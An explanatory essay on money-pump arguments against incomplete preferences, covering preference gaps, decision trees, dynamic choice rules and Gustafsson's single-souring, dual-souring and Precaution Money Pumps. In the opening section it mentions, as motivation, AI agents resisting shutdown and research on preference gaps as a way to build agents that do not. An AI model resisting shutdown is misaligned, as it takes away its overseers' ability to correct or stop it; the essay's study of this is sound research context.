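# Money-pump arguments against incomplete preferences and the dynamic choice defenses

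## Preference gaps, decision trees and money pumps

An agent has a preference gap between two options when it neither prefers one to the other nor counts them as equally good. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, rules out such gaps. In that theory, an agent assigns a number to every possible outcome and ranks its options by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. For any two options, either one average is higher or the two are equal, so the agent either prefers one option or counts them as equally good. Completeness is the requirement that an agent have no preference gaps. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that rationality requires completeness. They describe a series of trades that leaves an agent with gaps holding something worse than what it could have kept. Whether such an agent would make these trades depends on how it chooses over time, and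 much of the dispute is about that.

Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends each of the four basic axioms of expected utility theory with a money-pump argument, though he admits that for continuity he has only something close to a money pump. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all take completeness as a premise, so they also depend on whether rationality permits preference gaps. Many philosophers think it does, and the question drew new interest in the 2020s because, as *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* suggests, gaps might allow useful AI agents that do not resist shutdown.

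### Four ways to compare two options

The basic notion is weak preference. An agent weakly prefers prospect X to prospect Y, written X ≿ Y, when it regards X as at least as good as Y. A prospect is an outcome, or a lottery over outcomes, that a choice can lead to. For any two prospects, X ≿ Y may or may not hold, and Y ≿ X may or may not hold, which gives four possible cases.

| X ≿ Y? | Y ≿ X? | The agent's attitude | Written |
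|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strict preference for X | X ≻ Y |
| no | yes | strict preference for Y | Y ≻ X |
| yes | yes | indifference | X ∼ Y |
| no | no | preference gap | X ∥ Y |

Completeness is the condition that, for any two options, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. It rules out only the last row.

Whether the last row can ever apply depends on how preference is defined. If preferences are just patterns of choice, as the "revealed preference" school in economics holds, completeness is automatic, because an agent that faces X and Y has to end up with one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) grants this but notes that most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains choices, and someone can fail to reach a judgment. A behavioural definition can also allow gaps. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Elliott Thornley counts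 an agent as lacking a preference between two lotteries when it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. Both an indifferent agent and an agent with a gap fit that description, so distinguishing them takes a further criterion.

A small change to one option can distinguish indifference from a preference gap. A sweetening of X, written X+, is the same prospect made certainly better in one respect the agent cares about, and a souring, X−, is the same prospect made certainly worse in one such respect. Suppose an agent can have either of two pots, each with ten dollar bills in it, and is indifferent between them. Adding an eleventh bill to one pot will make the agent prefer it, because any improvement, however small, breaks indifference. Thornley contrasts this with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. An agent with no preference between these may still have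 none when the egg comes with an extra dollar, in which case the agent had a preference gap between the original options.

The test asks only that a gap survive *some* sweetenings and sourings. An egg with ten million dollars attached might well win.

Without such a test, the distinction between gaps and indifference would be idle. Gustafsson imagines taking an agent that satisfies expected utility theory and relabeling all its indifferences as gaps. The agent is no easier to exploit, and for practical purposes its preferences are the same. He therefore stipulates that a gap must survive at least some souring of at least one of the two options, and he treats a tie that any souring would break as indifference. He also makes the substantive assumption that this insensitivity applies to both options. If the agent still lacks a preference after a small worsening of the egg, it should also lack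 one after some small worsening of the album.

Philosophers of value apply the same test to incommensurability. Two alternatives are incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), Kay can take a six-day beach holiday with her children or a two-month course in oil painting. Neither is better for her, and a seventh day at the beach would not make the holiday better than the course. Incommensurability is about what the options are worth, whereas a preference gap is about the agent's attitude. A person may therefore have a gap between options that are not incommensurable, simply because comparing them would be too taxing.

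### A numerical example

Most of what follows uses six options. The agent has two ways of scoring an option as a whole and has not settled on either, so each option has two scores.

| Option | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | 11 | 11 |
| A | 10 | 10 |
| A− | 9 | 9 |
| A−− | 8 | 8 |
| B | 14 | 6 |
| B− | 13 | 5 |

The agent strictly prefers one option to another exactly when the first scores higher on both scales, and it is indifferent when both scores match. No two of these six options tie on only one scale, so we can ignore that case for now. A minus sign marks a small loss, such as a fee, that lowers the option's score by one point on each scale.

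The agent ranks the A options A+ ≻ A ≻ A− ≻ A−− and the B options B ≻ B−. Every A option has a preference gap with both B options, because even B− (13) scores higher than A+ (11) on the first scale, and even A−− (8) scores higher than B (6) on the second. Eight of the fifteen pairs are therefore gaps. The gaps are also fairly wide. If both of A's scores rise or fall by the same amount, the agent forms a preference between A and B only once the change exceeds four points.

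Unlike indifference, preference gaps are not transitive. The agent has a gap between A and B and a gap between B and A−, yet it prefers A to A−. No single utility function can therefore represent its preferences. Such a function would have to give A and B equal utility, since the agent prefers neither, and B and A− equal utility for the same reason. A and A− would then have equal utility, which contradicts A ≻ A−. *Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of an agent that has no preference between mushroom and anchovy pizza, or between anchovy and pepperoni, but prefers pepperoni to mushroom.

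According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), Leonard Savage already struggled in 1954 with how to distinguish indifference from incompleteness. He chose to work with the relation "is not preferred to", which is complete because no agent strictly prefers each of two options to the other. In the present example, though, this relation is not transitive, because the agent does not prefer A to B and does not prefer B to A−, but does prefer A to A−.

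The two-scale example is the simplest case of a general model, in which a set of utility functions represents an agent's incomplete preferences and the agent prefers one option to another when every function in the set ranks it higher. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) showed that without completeness, a standard list of axioms yields preferences that can be represented by a convex set of expected utilities, which is a set that contains every weighted average of its members. Adding these averages to the example does not change the agent's preferences, since an option that scores higher on both scales also scores higher on every weighted average of them. The agent in the example has not settled on any weights. If it settled on equal weights, A and B would both score 10 and it would be indifferent between them, while it would prefer A+ (11) to B and B to A− (9).

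### The dean and the three contracts

The first money pump targeted cyclic preferences, not incomplete ones. In Gustafsson's retelling, set in 1955, a candidate has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The dean also has an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up in rank is worth more than $500, but prefers assistant to full, because the extra $1,000 is worth more than the higher rank. The candidate pays the dean a $20 bribe to swap the full professorship for the assistant one, another $20 to move up to associate, and another $20 to return to full. The candidate then has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

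The money-pump story comes from Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, who credit Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with the idea. In it, a "cynical department head" charges a Mr. S. $25 a swap. The same paper takes completeness as an axiom, though Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes wonder whether it makes sense to ask if the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*. They suggest reading the axiom as a limit on which options belong in one ranking.

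A money pump is a known series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. A money-pump *argument* is an argument that preferences of a certain kind are irrational because an otherwise rational agent who had them would lose in this way. One can accept that the dean gets his $60 and still reject that conclusion by blaming the loss on something else, such as the candidate's ignorance or poor planning. In Gustafsson's view, the size of the loss does not matter, because paying anything for what was free is already a symptom of irrationality. Nor does it help to reply that the candidate would soon change preferences, since having to give up cyclic preferences to escape the dean supports the argument's conclusion.

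A money-pump argument must assume that the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance, because someone who loses money to a better-informed trader need not be irrational. In many retellings, the offers come as a surprise. Advance knowledge is a demanding condition, and the dean's original scheme fails under it. Suppose the candidate knows that there will be exactly three offers, and that the bribes are too small to change any of the preferences. At the third offer, the candidate would pay to go from associate to full professor. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending up as a full professor $60 down, and the candidate would rather stay an assistant professor. So the candidate pays $20 once, stops there, and has a contract that is worth the bribe.

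But a cleverer dean can rearrange the offers. In the version Gustafsson relies on, the candidate can pay a small sum at the outset to keep the full professorship for good. A candidate who refuses is offered the associate post, and one who refuses that too makes a last choice between assistant and full. The candidate foresees choosing assistant at the last step, and therefore accepting the associate post at the second. So the first choice is effectively between the associate post and the full professorship minus the small sum. The candidate pays, though refusing both offers and then choosing the full professorship would have cost nothing. Foresight therefore doesn't protect a candidate with circular preferences. This leaves open whether it protects an agent whose preferences have gaps, because such an agent often has no definite later choice to foresee.

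### Decision trees and rules for choosing

Decision theorists draw such schemes as decision trees. Each point of choice is a node, the branches leaving it are the options there, and a branch ends either at another node or at a final prospect. Here is the dean's original scheme:

```
Node 1 -- refuse --> full professorship, nothing paid
  |
accept
  |
Node 2 -- refuse --> assistant professorship, $20 paid
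  |
accept
  |
Node 3 -- refuse --> associate professorship, $40 paid
  |
accept
  |
  +----------------> full professorship, $60 paid
```

The agent starts at the first node and has the same preferences throughout the tree. A plan is a full set of choices in the tree, such as "accept at node 1, refuse at node 2". This tree has four final prospects, each reached by a different plan. Some trees also contain chance nodes, where a coin toss or the weather determines the branch and the agent knows only the probabilities.

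A tree shows what an agent can do. To get from there to what it may rationally do takes a rule, and the usual one for incomplete preferences is maximality: an agent may choose an option if it strictly prefers no other available option to it. Given A, A− and B, the agent of the numerical example may take A or B but may not take A−, since it prefers A. Given only A− and B, it may take either. A stricter rule would demand an option that the agent weakly prefers to every alternative. With complete preferences the two rules always agree, but an agent choosing between A and B would find that nothing meets the stricter one. Circular preferences defeat even maximality, since each of the dean's three contracts loses to another, and this was the complaint that Davidson and colleagues made before they brought in the bribes. (Gustafsson's own verdict on gaps is slightly more guarded. He says that taking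 either option is "not irrational", and doubts that it is positively permitted, but he does not think his arguments turn on the difference.)

Maximality applies to a set of available options, and that set shrinks as the agent moves through a decision tree. Decision-tree separability is the principle that what it is rational to choose at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach from that node. The argument for it is the same as the argument against honouring sunk costs, namely that an option the agent has passed up is no longer available. Together, the two principles imply that the agent may not choose A− while A is available, but may choose it at a later node where only A− and B remain, even though it could have had A earlier.

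How much this exposes an agent to loss depends on how it connects one choice with the next. A myopic chooser judges each choice as if it were the last, which is how the candidate lost $60. A naive chooser picks the best plan now available without asking whether it will keep to it (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the naive and myopic approaches as one, but Gustafsson separates them). A sophisticated chooser uses backward induction, working from the last nodes of the tree to the first, to predict its later choices, and takes those predictions into account when choosing now. A resolute chooser adopts a plan and carries it out at later nodes, even where it would have chosen differently had it considered only the options still open.

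## The single-souring money pump and its close relatives

In the simplest money pump against preference gaps, the agent starts with A. An exploiter offers to swap A for B and, if the agent accepts, offers to swap B for A−, which is A minus a small fee. The agent knows about both offers from the start. Gustafsson calls this the single-souring money pump because only A appears in a soured version.

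```
Node 1 -- refuse --> A   (10, 10)
  |
accept
  |
Node 2 -- refuse --> B   (14, 6)
  |
accept
  |
  +----------------> A-  (9, 9)
```

The numbers are the scores from the two-scale example. Swapping A for B gains four points on the first scale and loses four on the second, so the agent has no preference against it. Swapping B for A− loses five points on the first scale and gains three on the second, so the agent has no preference against that either. After both trades, the agent is one point lower on each scale. It ends up with A−, though it strictly prefers A and could have kept A by refusing the first offer.

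The pump works only if the fee is small enough to leave a preferential gap between A− and B. An agent that weighted the two scales equally might well accept the first trade, but it would refuse the second because it would prefer B to A−. The agent with the gap will consider the second trade at any fee below four points.

At node 1, this agent cannot foresee which option it will take at node 2, because it might take either. If it tosses a coin at each node, it ends up with A half the time, B a quarter of the time and A− a quarter of the time. If it went through the tree ten times, starting with A each time, it would have about a 94% chance of paying the fee at least once. But its preferences don't require it to toss coins, and an agent with the same preferences that always happened to keep B at node 2 would never pay.

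### Forcing and non-forcing pumps

Gustafsson traces the pump to a 1997 essay by the philosopher Ruth Chang, who holds that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Martin Peterson used the pump to argue against parity in *Parity, Clumpiness and Rational Choice* (2007). His central premise is that value guides choice. One may not choose the less valuable of two things, but one may choose either if they are equally valuable, on a par, or in the same "clump" of roughly equal things. If so, an agent may trade A for B and B for A−, so an exploiter can pump the agent.

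Gustafsson objects that Peterson's case for the first trade tacitly assumes a myopic agent. Someone who may choose B when the only alternative is A is not necessarily permitted to choose a node that leads to either B or A−. Even if both trades are permissible, the agent did not have to make them. Gustafsson's classification of money pumps, which builds on a distinction he drew with Nicolas Espinoza in 2010, separates cases where the agent may make the trades from cases where the agent must.

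| Kind of pump | Rational status of going along with it | Is the single-souring pump of this kind? |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing | required at every step | no |
| Permitting | permitted at every step | only if a gap makes both options permitted |
| Non-prohibiting | irrational at no step | yes, if the first trade is not irrational |
| Non-forcing | irrational at no step, and not required at some step | yes, if the first trade is not irrational |

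The middle rows differ because Gustafsson doubts that a choice across a gap is positively permitted. For most purposes, it matters only whether a pump is forcing. The dean's rearranged offers were forcing, since the candidate's preferences required him to pay at the outset. The single-souring pump is not, because refusing either offer would have suited the agent's preferences just as well. It shows only that an agent with a gap *can* lose without ever acting against a preference.

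The pump is therefore an unreliable way to make money, because the exploiter has to hand over B before it can collect the fee, and the agent may then keep B. Among agents that decide by coin toss and accept the first trade, half do. The exploiter has then swapped B for A, which it may not have wanted to do, and the agent has lost nothing by its own preferences. Gustafsson also points out another weakness of non-forcing pumps. Since the agent's preferences leave it some freedom, a further requirement of rationality could rule out the losing path without conflicting with any of them. One such requirement is a rule against taking anything worse than an option the agent has already turned down.

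### A losing sequence without a losing step

A scheme that works only some of the time might still reveal a fault in the agents it exploits. Gustafsson thinks that an agent who accepts both trades is irrational because it violates what he calls the Principle of Unexploitability. Suppose an agent knows the whole tree and prefers X to a souring of it, X−. Suppose also that only one available plan amounts to walking away from all of an exploiter's offers, and that this plan leads to X. Under the principle, a rational agent then does not follow a plan that leads to X−. In the pump, walking away means refusing at node 1 and keeping A, so an agent that ends up with A− violates the principle.

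The condition about walking away narrows the principle quite a bit. Gustafsson objects specifically to paying an exploiter for what one could have kept for free. He does not think it is always a sign of irrationality to end up with something worse than another sequence of choices would have brought, since some clearly rational preferences would then count as irrational in cases with an infinite series of trades.

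Unexploitability implies that a sequence of choices is irrational as a whole. To show that an individual choice is irrational, Gustafsson uses the Principle of Rational Decomposition: if an agent's sequence of choices is irrational but its beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of those choices is irrational. He argues that agents act only at particular moments. If a requirement ruled out the sequence but nothing the agent believed, preferred or chose at any moment, it could not guide the agent away from the loss at any moment. One could reply that the requirement forbids the last choice, which completes the sequence. But then that choice is irrational, as Rational Decomposition implies.

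Some combinations of acts seem wrong even though each act is fine on its own. Suppose that doing both of two acts has the worst result, doing exactly one has the best, and doing neither falls in between. For someone who will in fact do neither, each act alone would be an improvement, so each seems permitted, but doing both is not. Gustafsson accepts such cases when the two acts belong to a single choice, but denies that they carry over to acts chosen one after the other, as in a money pump.

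The candidate with circular preferences may lose money through choices that each make sense given those preferences. Rational Decomposition's proviso about beliefs and preferences allows for this, because the fault can lie in the preferences themselves.

In the single-souring pump, the two principles imply that if the agent accepts both trades, then either one of the trades is irrational or something was wrong with the agent's beliefs or preferences from the start. This is puzzling because neither trade looked irrational, the agent's beliefs about the tree are correct, and blaming its preferences at this point would assume what the money-pump argument is supposed to prove.

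One way out is to reject Rational Decomposition. Rabinowicz (2012), in *Value Relations Revisited*, proposes a counter-example that happens to match the two-scale example. The agent is undecided between two complete rankings, B ≻ A ≻ A− (the first scale) and A ≻ A− ≻ B (the second). It may trade A for B because the first ranking puts B above A, and then B for A− because the second puts A− above B. But both rankings put A above A−, so the sequence of trades is irrational although neither trade is irrational on its own.

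Gustafsson replies that the example as it stands makes the agent myopic, since the comparison of B with A settles the first trade only if the agent ignores what might come next. Rabinowicz suggested to him that the example could be repaired by making the agent wrongly confident that it will keep B. Gustafsson responds with his original argument that the irrationality of the sequence alone would never guide the agent away from completing it. This will not persuade anyone who thinks that a standard of rationality can assess a stretch of behaviour without guiding it at any one moment. But in the repaired example the agent loses partly because it has a false belief, and such a loss is weaker evidence that the sequence was irrational.

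Gustafsson keeps both principles and looks for the faulty choice. One argument locates it in the second trade. An agent at node 2 might reason that its first trade was rational, but would not have been if it led to A−, so it must keep B. Gustafsson calls this reasoning forward induction and rejects it because it violates decision-tree separability, since A is no longer available at node 2 and should not affect the choice there.

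Gustafsson concludes that accepting the first trade is irrational, whatever the agent would go on to do at node 2. An agent that looks back from A− has no reason to regret the second trade, where it gave up only B, which it does not prefer to A−. It should instead regret giving up A. The same conclusion follows looking forward from node 1, since accepting cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to A but can lead to something it likes less. On this view the single-souring pump fails, because a rational agent keeps A. (Gustafsson then uses the same reasoning against the agent, in a pump that is meant to be forcing.) The conclusion is a little strange, because it rules out trading A for B in this tree even though the agent does not prefer A to B and could keep B by refusing the second trade.

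### Souring both options

A cautious agent can avoid exploitation in the single-souring pump by refusing the first offer, which secures A. The dual-souring money pump, which Gustafsson credits to Peter Hammond (1988), has no such safe option.

```
Node 1 ----> Node 2 ----> A-  (9, 9)
  |            |
  |            +--------> B   (14, 6)
  |
  +--------> Node 3 ----> B-  (13, 5)
               |
               +--------> A   (10, 10)
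```

At both node 2 and node 3, the agent chooses between two options separated by a preferential gap, and one of them is a soured version of an option available on the other branch. Going to node 2 risks getting A− when A was available, and going to node 3 risks getting B− when B was available, so neither branch is the cautious choice. An agent that tosses a coin at every node has a one-in-four chance of each outcome, so it ends up with a soured option half the time.

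This scheme is no better at making money than the single-souring pump. Suppose the agent starts with A and chooses by tossing a coin. Half the time, it ends up with B or B−, and the exploiter has given up one of these in exchange for A. The exploiter may not want that trade, and it does not clearly harm the agent, which does not prefer A to either of them. An agent that ends up with B− has missed out on B, but it never had B. It has paid for something it could have kept for free only if it ends up with A−, and the chance of that is still one in four. The agent can also avoid this loss, since it can always take B at node 2 or A at node 3.

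The same kind of tree does make the puzzle about sequences harder to escape. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* describes someone who picks coffee or tea and can then keep that drink or switch to a slightly worse version of the one they turned down. Switching leaves them with a worse drink than they could have had, and staying does not. The paper sets out three principles that each seem plausible:

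- The money-pump principle: where no risk is involved, a sequence known to end in something worse than another available sequence would bring is less rational than a sequence not known to do so.
- The sequence principle: if one sequence is more rational than another, some of the choices in them must differ in a way that favours it.
- The availability principle: where only the value of the options matters, one option can be more rational than another only if some difference between the options now available favours it.

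The options in the two-scale example show that the three principles cannot all be true. Suppose the agent has chosen B− over A+ and can now keep B− or switch to A. Switching would leave it with A when it could have had A+, so by the money-pump principle, switching is less rational than staying. Both sequences begin with the same choice, so by the sequence principle, the difference must lie in the last choice, and choosing B− must be more rational than choosing A. Now suppose the agent has instead chosen A over B and can keep A or switch to B−. By the same reasoning, choosing A must be more rational than choosing B−. But the agent faces the same two options in both cases, so by the availability principle, these conclusions cannot both be true.

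*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* gives up the money-pump principle and concludes that people can money-pump themselves without being any less rational. Rejecting the availability principle would make sunk costs count. The paper allows an agent to break a tie by considering what it passed up, but holds that rationality cannot require this. For example, if someone has half-built a canal, and finishing it and abandoning it are now equally good for them, they may finish it because they started it, but they need not.

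Rejecting the sequence principle is no better, according to the paper. The choice and the sequence would then get separate verdicts, which could conflict. If nothing settles the conflict, there is no overall answer about what it is rational to do. If the verdict on the choice always takes priority, the verdict on the sequence has no force. If the verdict on the sequence sometimes takes priority, sunk costs matter after all.

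The paper also compares the agent at two times to two players in a game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. On the paper's account, neither player is irrational. Gustafsson rejects an earlier version of this comparison, by Brian Hedden, because the prisoners have different preferences, whereas an agent in a money pump has the same preferences throughout. Gustafsson also argues that the agent knows what it chose earlier, so it should have no trouble coordinating with itself.

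*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* describes a game that avoids the problem of different preferences. One player picks A or B, the other picks "stay" or "switch", and neither has a preference between any A option and any B option. Neither player can get a preferred outcome by changing only their own move, but if the second player switches, both end up with something worse than they could have had. The game matches the dual-souring pump much more closely than the prisoner's dilemma does. It does not fully answer Gustafsson's point about coordination, because an agent at its last node knows what it passed up and can easily avoid the loss. Defenders and critics of the availability principle disagree about whether the agent has any reason to avoid the loss when it has no preference between its remaining options.

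## Money pumps meant to force a loss

Gustafsson holds that a rational agent has to refuse the first offer in the single-souring pump. He designs a second pump, meant to be forcing, to exploit that caution.

### The precaution principle

Minimal Unidimensional Precaution is a principle for choices in two steps. At the first node, the agent can take X or go on. If it goes on, it chooses between Y and X−, a souring of X. The agent knows all this in advance, prefers X to X−, and does not prefer Y to X−. Under the principle, a rational agent in this position takes X. In the single-souring pump, X is A, X− is A− and Y is B. Going on might leave the agent with A−, which is worse than A, and cannot get it anything it prefers to A.

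Gustafsson derives the principle from four others. Two have already appeared, decision-tree separability and Rational Decomposition. The latter is that an irrational sequence of choices must contain an irrational choice if the agent's beliefs and preferences are rational. The third, the Irrationality of Single Sourings, is that it is irrational to pass up X and then take X−. The fourth, Future-Choice Independence, is that whether a choice and the beliefs and preferences behind it are rational does not depend on what the agent actually chooses later. The derivation for the single-souring pump runs as follows.

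1. Suppose the agent accepts the first trade and that this violates no requirement of rationality. Its beliefs and preferences are then rational too.
2. Imagine that it goes on to take A−. Its beliefs and preferences up to that point would be the same as if it had kept B, because a choice does not alter the past. By Future-Choice Independence, they would also still be rational.
3. By the Irrationality of Single Sourings, the sequence that ends in A− is irrational. By Rational Decomposition, so is at least one of the two choices in it.
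4. The second choice is not irrational. The agent does not prefer B to A−, and by separability it no longer matters that A was once available.
5. The first choice would therefore be irrational if the agent went on to take A−. By Future-Choice Independence, it is irrational whatever the agent takes later, which contradicts the supposition.

The last step implies that even an agent that keeps B is irrational. In 2016, Gustafsson held instead that accepting the first trade was irrational if the agent later took A−, but permitted if it kept B. He gave up this view because it made the rationality of a choice depend on events that had not happened yet. Future-Choice Independence still allows the agent's predictions about its later choices to affect whether its first choice is rational, because the agent already has those predictions when it first chooses.

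The Irrationality of Single Sourings covers more cases than the Principle of Unexploitability, which concerns only what an agent could have had by refusing every offer. Gustafsson needs the wider principle because one step of his pump compares B with B−, and B is not what the agent gets by refusing every offer. Its wider scope also makes the principle easier to resist, since someone can accept that it is irrational to pay an exploiter for nothing and still doubt that every two-step sequence ending in a soured option is irrational.

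Gustafsson also offers a more general rule, precautionary backward induction, for which he thinks the argument is slightly less conclusive. The rule uses the notion of a rationally allowed outcome of an option, which is any prospect the agent could reach by taking that option and making no irrational choice afterwards. It is irrational to choose one option over another if two conditions hold:

- some allowed outcome of the first option is worse, by the agent's preferences, than some allowed outcome of the second;
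- no allowed outcome of the second option is worse than any allowed outcome of the first.

In the single-souring pump, the allowed outcomes of accepting the first trade are B and A−, and the only allowed outcome of refusing it is A. Accepting is irrational because A− is worse than A and neither B nor A− is better than A.

### The Precaution Money Pump

In the Precaution Money Pump, the agent again starts with A and receives up to four offers. Accepting any offer ends the series. If the agent refuses all four, it keeps A and pays nothing.

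```
Node 1 -- accept --> A-   (9, 9)
  |
refuse
  |
Node 2 -- accept --> A--  (8, 8)
  |
refuse
  |
Node 3 -- accept --> B    (14, 6)
  |
refuse
  |
Node 4 -- accept --> B-   (13, 5)
  |
refuse
  |
  +----------------> A    (10, 10)
```

A sophisticated agent works backwards from the last offer. At node 4 it has a preferential gap between A and B−, so it might choose either.

At node 3, the agent can take B at once or go on to node 4, where it might end up with B−. It prefers B to B− and does not prefer A to B−. This situation meets the conditions of the precaution principle, so the agent must accept B.

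At node 2, the agent foresees that refusing would lead to B, so its choice is effectively between A−− and B. It has a preferential gap between these too, so it might take either.

At node 1, the agent can take A− or go on to node 2, where it might end up with A−−. It prefers A− to A−− and does not prefer B to A−−, so the precaution principle applies again and the agent must accept A−. It therefore pays a one-point fee to keep A, though it could have kept A for free.

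Unlike in the earlier schemes, the exploiter collects the fee without having to hand over B, because the agent accepts the first offer. The agent in effect pays the exploiter to go away, much as the candidate pays a small sum at the outset in the dean's rearranged scheme. But the candidate pays because he can foresee exactly what he would choose later, whereas the agent with a gap pays because it cannot rule out a later choice that would leave it worse off.

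The fee could also be much larger than one point, because the reasoning at node 2 requires only that the soured version of A still has a gap with B, whose second score is 6. The exploiter could ask for 3.8 points at node 1 and 3.9 at node 2, leaving the agent with scores of 6.2 or 6.1 on both scales.

Gustafsson notes that a longer version can ruin the agent, provided that the agent's gaps persist as small payments add up. The exploiter adds rounds before the original one, with larger payments in the earlier rounds. Suppose there are two rounds. The agent knows that if it reached the second, it would pay one point and end up with (9, 9), so refusing the last offer in the first round leads to (9, 9) instead of (10, 10). The exploiter lowers the four offers in the first round by one point each, to (8, 8), (7, 7), (13, 5) and (12, 4). The gaps fall in the same places as before, and the agent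 now pays two points as a precaution at the first offer. With ten rounds it would pay ten points and be left with nothing on either scale, although it could have kept A by refusing all forty offers.

### Trust after an irrational choice

The argument above seems to share a known weakness of backward induction. To decide what to do at node 1, the agent predicts what it would do at node 4. But if refusing A− at node 1 is irrational, an agent at node 4 has already made at least one irrational choice, so it is unclear why the agent at node 1 should expect to choose rationally at node 4.

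Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, agree that it is implausible to assume continued rationality at such nodes. They argue that the worry does not arise in "BI-terminating" problems, where at every node backward induction recommends a choice that ends the problem. The dean's rearranged offers are BI-terminating because the candidate would accept the associate post at the second offer and pays at the first, and either choice ends the scheme. The Precaution Money Pump is not BI-terminating, because at node 2 the agent may refuse and face a further offer.

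Gustafsson therefore gives a separate proof for it. He assumes only that the agent stays rational, and trusts its own rationality, at nodes it can reach without choosing irrationally. The proof refutes three suppositions in turn.

1. Suppose the agent can reach nodes 2, 3 and 4 without an irrational choice. It can then trust itself to be rational at node 4, where it might take either A or B−. By precaution, refusing B at node 3 is irrational. But then the agent cannot reach node 4 without an irrational choice after all. So it must be irrational to refuse at one or more of the first three nodes.
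2. Suppose the agent can reach nodes 2 and 3 without an irrational choice. The irrational refusal must then be the one at node 3, so the agent would accept B there. At node 2 it might take A−− or B, and by precaution it is irrational to refuse A− at node 1. This contradicts the supposition, so it must be irrational to refuse at node 1 or node 2.
3. Suppose the agent can reach node 2 without an irrational choice. The irrational refusal must then be the one at node 2, so the agent would accept A−− there. But it prefers A− to A−−, so it is irrational to refuse A− at node 1. This again contradicts the supposition.

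Refusing A− at node 1 is therefore irrational, and the proof never relies on the agent choosing well after a mistake. The first two steps need precaution, but the third does not, because the agent prefers the smaller fee to the larger one. Anyone who rejects precaution can accept the rest of the proof and still deny that the agent must pay.

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, also do not assume that an agent expects to choose rationally after an irrational choice. They target agents that care whether the odds are known. Such an agent might prefer a bet on a coin landing heads to a bet on the existence of extraterrestrial life, and also prefer a bet on tails to a bet against extraterrestrial life. Some theories explain these attitudes by preference gaps. Elga and Gustafsson direct their pump at agents with complete preferences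 and leave cases with gaps to Gustafsson's arguments for completeness. Gustafsson added to those arguments in 2025 with *A Behavioural Money-Pump Argument for Completeness*.

Their proof depends on that restriction. Suppose the agent learns that exactly one of the two propositions, heads and extraterrestrial life, is true. Completeness then requires it to weakly prefer either the bet on tails to the bet on heads or the reverse. In either case, it loses one of its original preferences, and it would also have lost that preference had it learned that the propositions were both true or both false. The pump exploits this predictable reversal. An agent with a gap between the two coin bets at that point would fit neither case, so the proof would not apply to it.

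### The premises of the completeness argument

Gustafsson lists ten premises for his argument.

| Premise | Content |
|---|---|
| Backward induction | The agent predicts its later choices, at nodes it can reach without an irrational choice, and chooses in the light of them. |
| Principle of Unexploitability | A rational agent does not pay an exploiter for what it could have kept by walking away. |
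| Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity | If a gap survives some souring of one option, it also survives some souring of the other. |
| Decision-tree separability | What it is rational to choose at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach from it. |
| Irrationality of Single Sourings | It is irrational to pass up an option and then take a soured version of it. |
| Possibility of the pump | An agent could face these four offers. |
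| Future-Choice Independence | The rational status of a choice does not depend on what the agent in fact chooses later. |
| Principle of Preferential Invulnerability | Preferences are irrational if they would force an otherwise rational agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation. |
| Principle of Rational Decomposition | An irrational sequence contains an irrational choice, unless the agent's beliefs or preferences are irrational. |
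| Weak Insensitivity to Souring | A gap survives some souring of at least one of the two options. |

The last premise is a stipulation about what counts as a gap. Three others (the Irrationality of Single Sourings, Future-Choice Independence and Rational Decomposition) are needed only to establish precaution, so someone who accepts precaution outright can drop them. Given Preferential Invulnerability, living in a world without exploiters would not help an agent. The pump only has to be possible, because the loss is meant to reveal a fault in the preferences, not to predict what will happen to people who have them.

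An argument with this many premises is quite different from a mathematical result about preferences. *There are no coherence theorems* contrasts money-pump arguments with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which derives expected utility theory from axioms that include completeness. One can prove the theorem without any substantive assumptions, but a money-pump argument for one of the axioms needs such assumptions, and they might be false.

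Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank options a certain way if one were to compare them. His conclusion therefore does not require an agent to have compared every possible pair of options in advance, which would be absurd. The agent needs only a procedure for comparing any two options when needed, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum. This answers the objection that limited minds cannot make every comparison in advance, but not the objection that some comparisons have no answer for a procedure to find.

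### Gaps that tolerate souring on only one side

The pump uses soured versions of both A and B, so the argument needs Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity. Gustafsson argues that a gap reflects some perplexity about how the options compare. If the perplexity is great enough for the gap to remain when one option is made slightly worse, the gap should also remain when the other is made slightly worse instead.

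The premise is weaker than it sounds, because the two losses need not be equal. If B scored (14, 9.9) and A still scored (10, 10), the gap would remain after souring B by almost four points, but souring A by a tenth of a point would be enough to close it. This very lopsided case satisfies the principle, and the exploiter could still run the pump with tiny fees.

A real exception requires an option that cannot get even slightly worse without the agent forming a preference. The two-scale example includes one if A and B tie on a single scale, as they do when B scores (14, 10). Suppose the agent prefers one option to another only when the first scores higher on both scales. Then it has no preference between A and B, even if B drops to (13, 9), but it prefers B to any soured version of A. The Precaution Money Pump therefore fails. The agent prefers B to A−− at node 2 and to A− at node 1, so it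 refuses both fees and takes B at node 3.

Whether this counts against the principle depends on how the agent treats such ties. It seems more natural to prefer an option that is better on one scale and no worse on the other. An agent that did so would prefer B to A, so there would be no gap between them and no exception to the principle.

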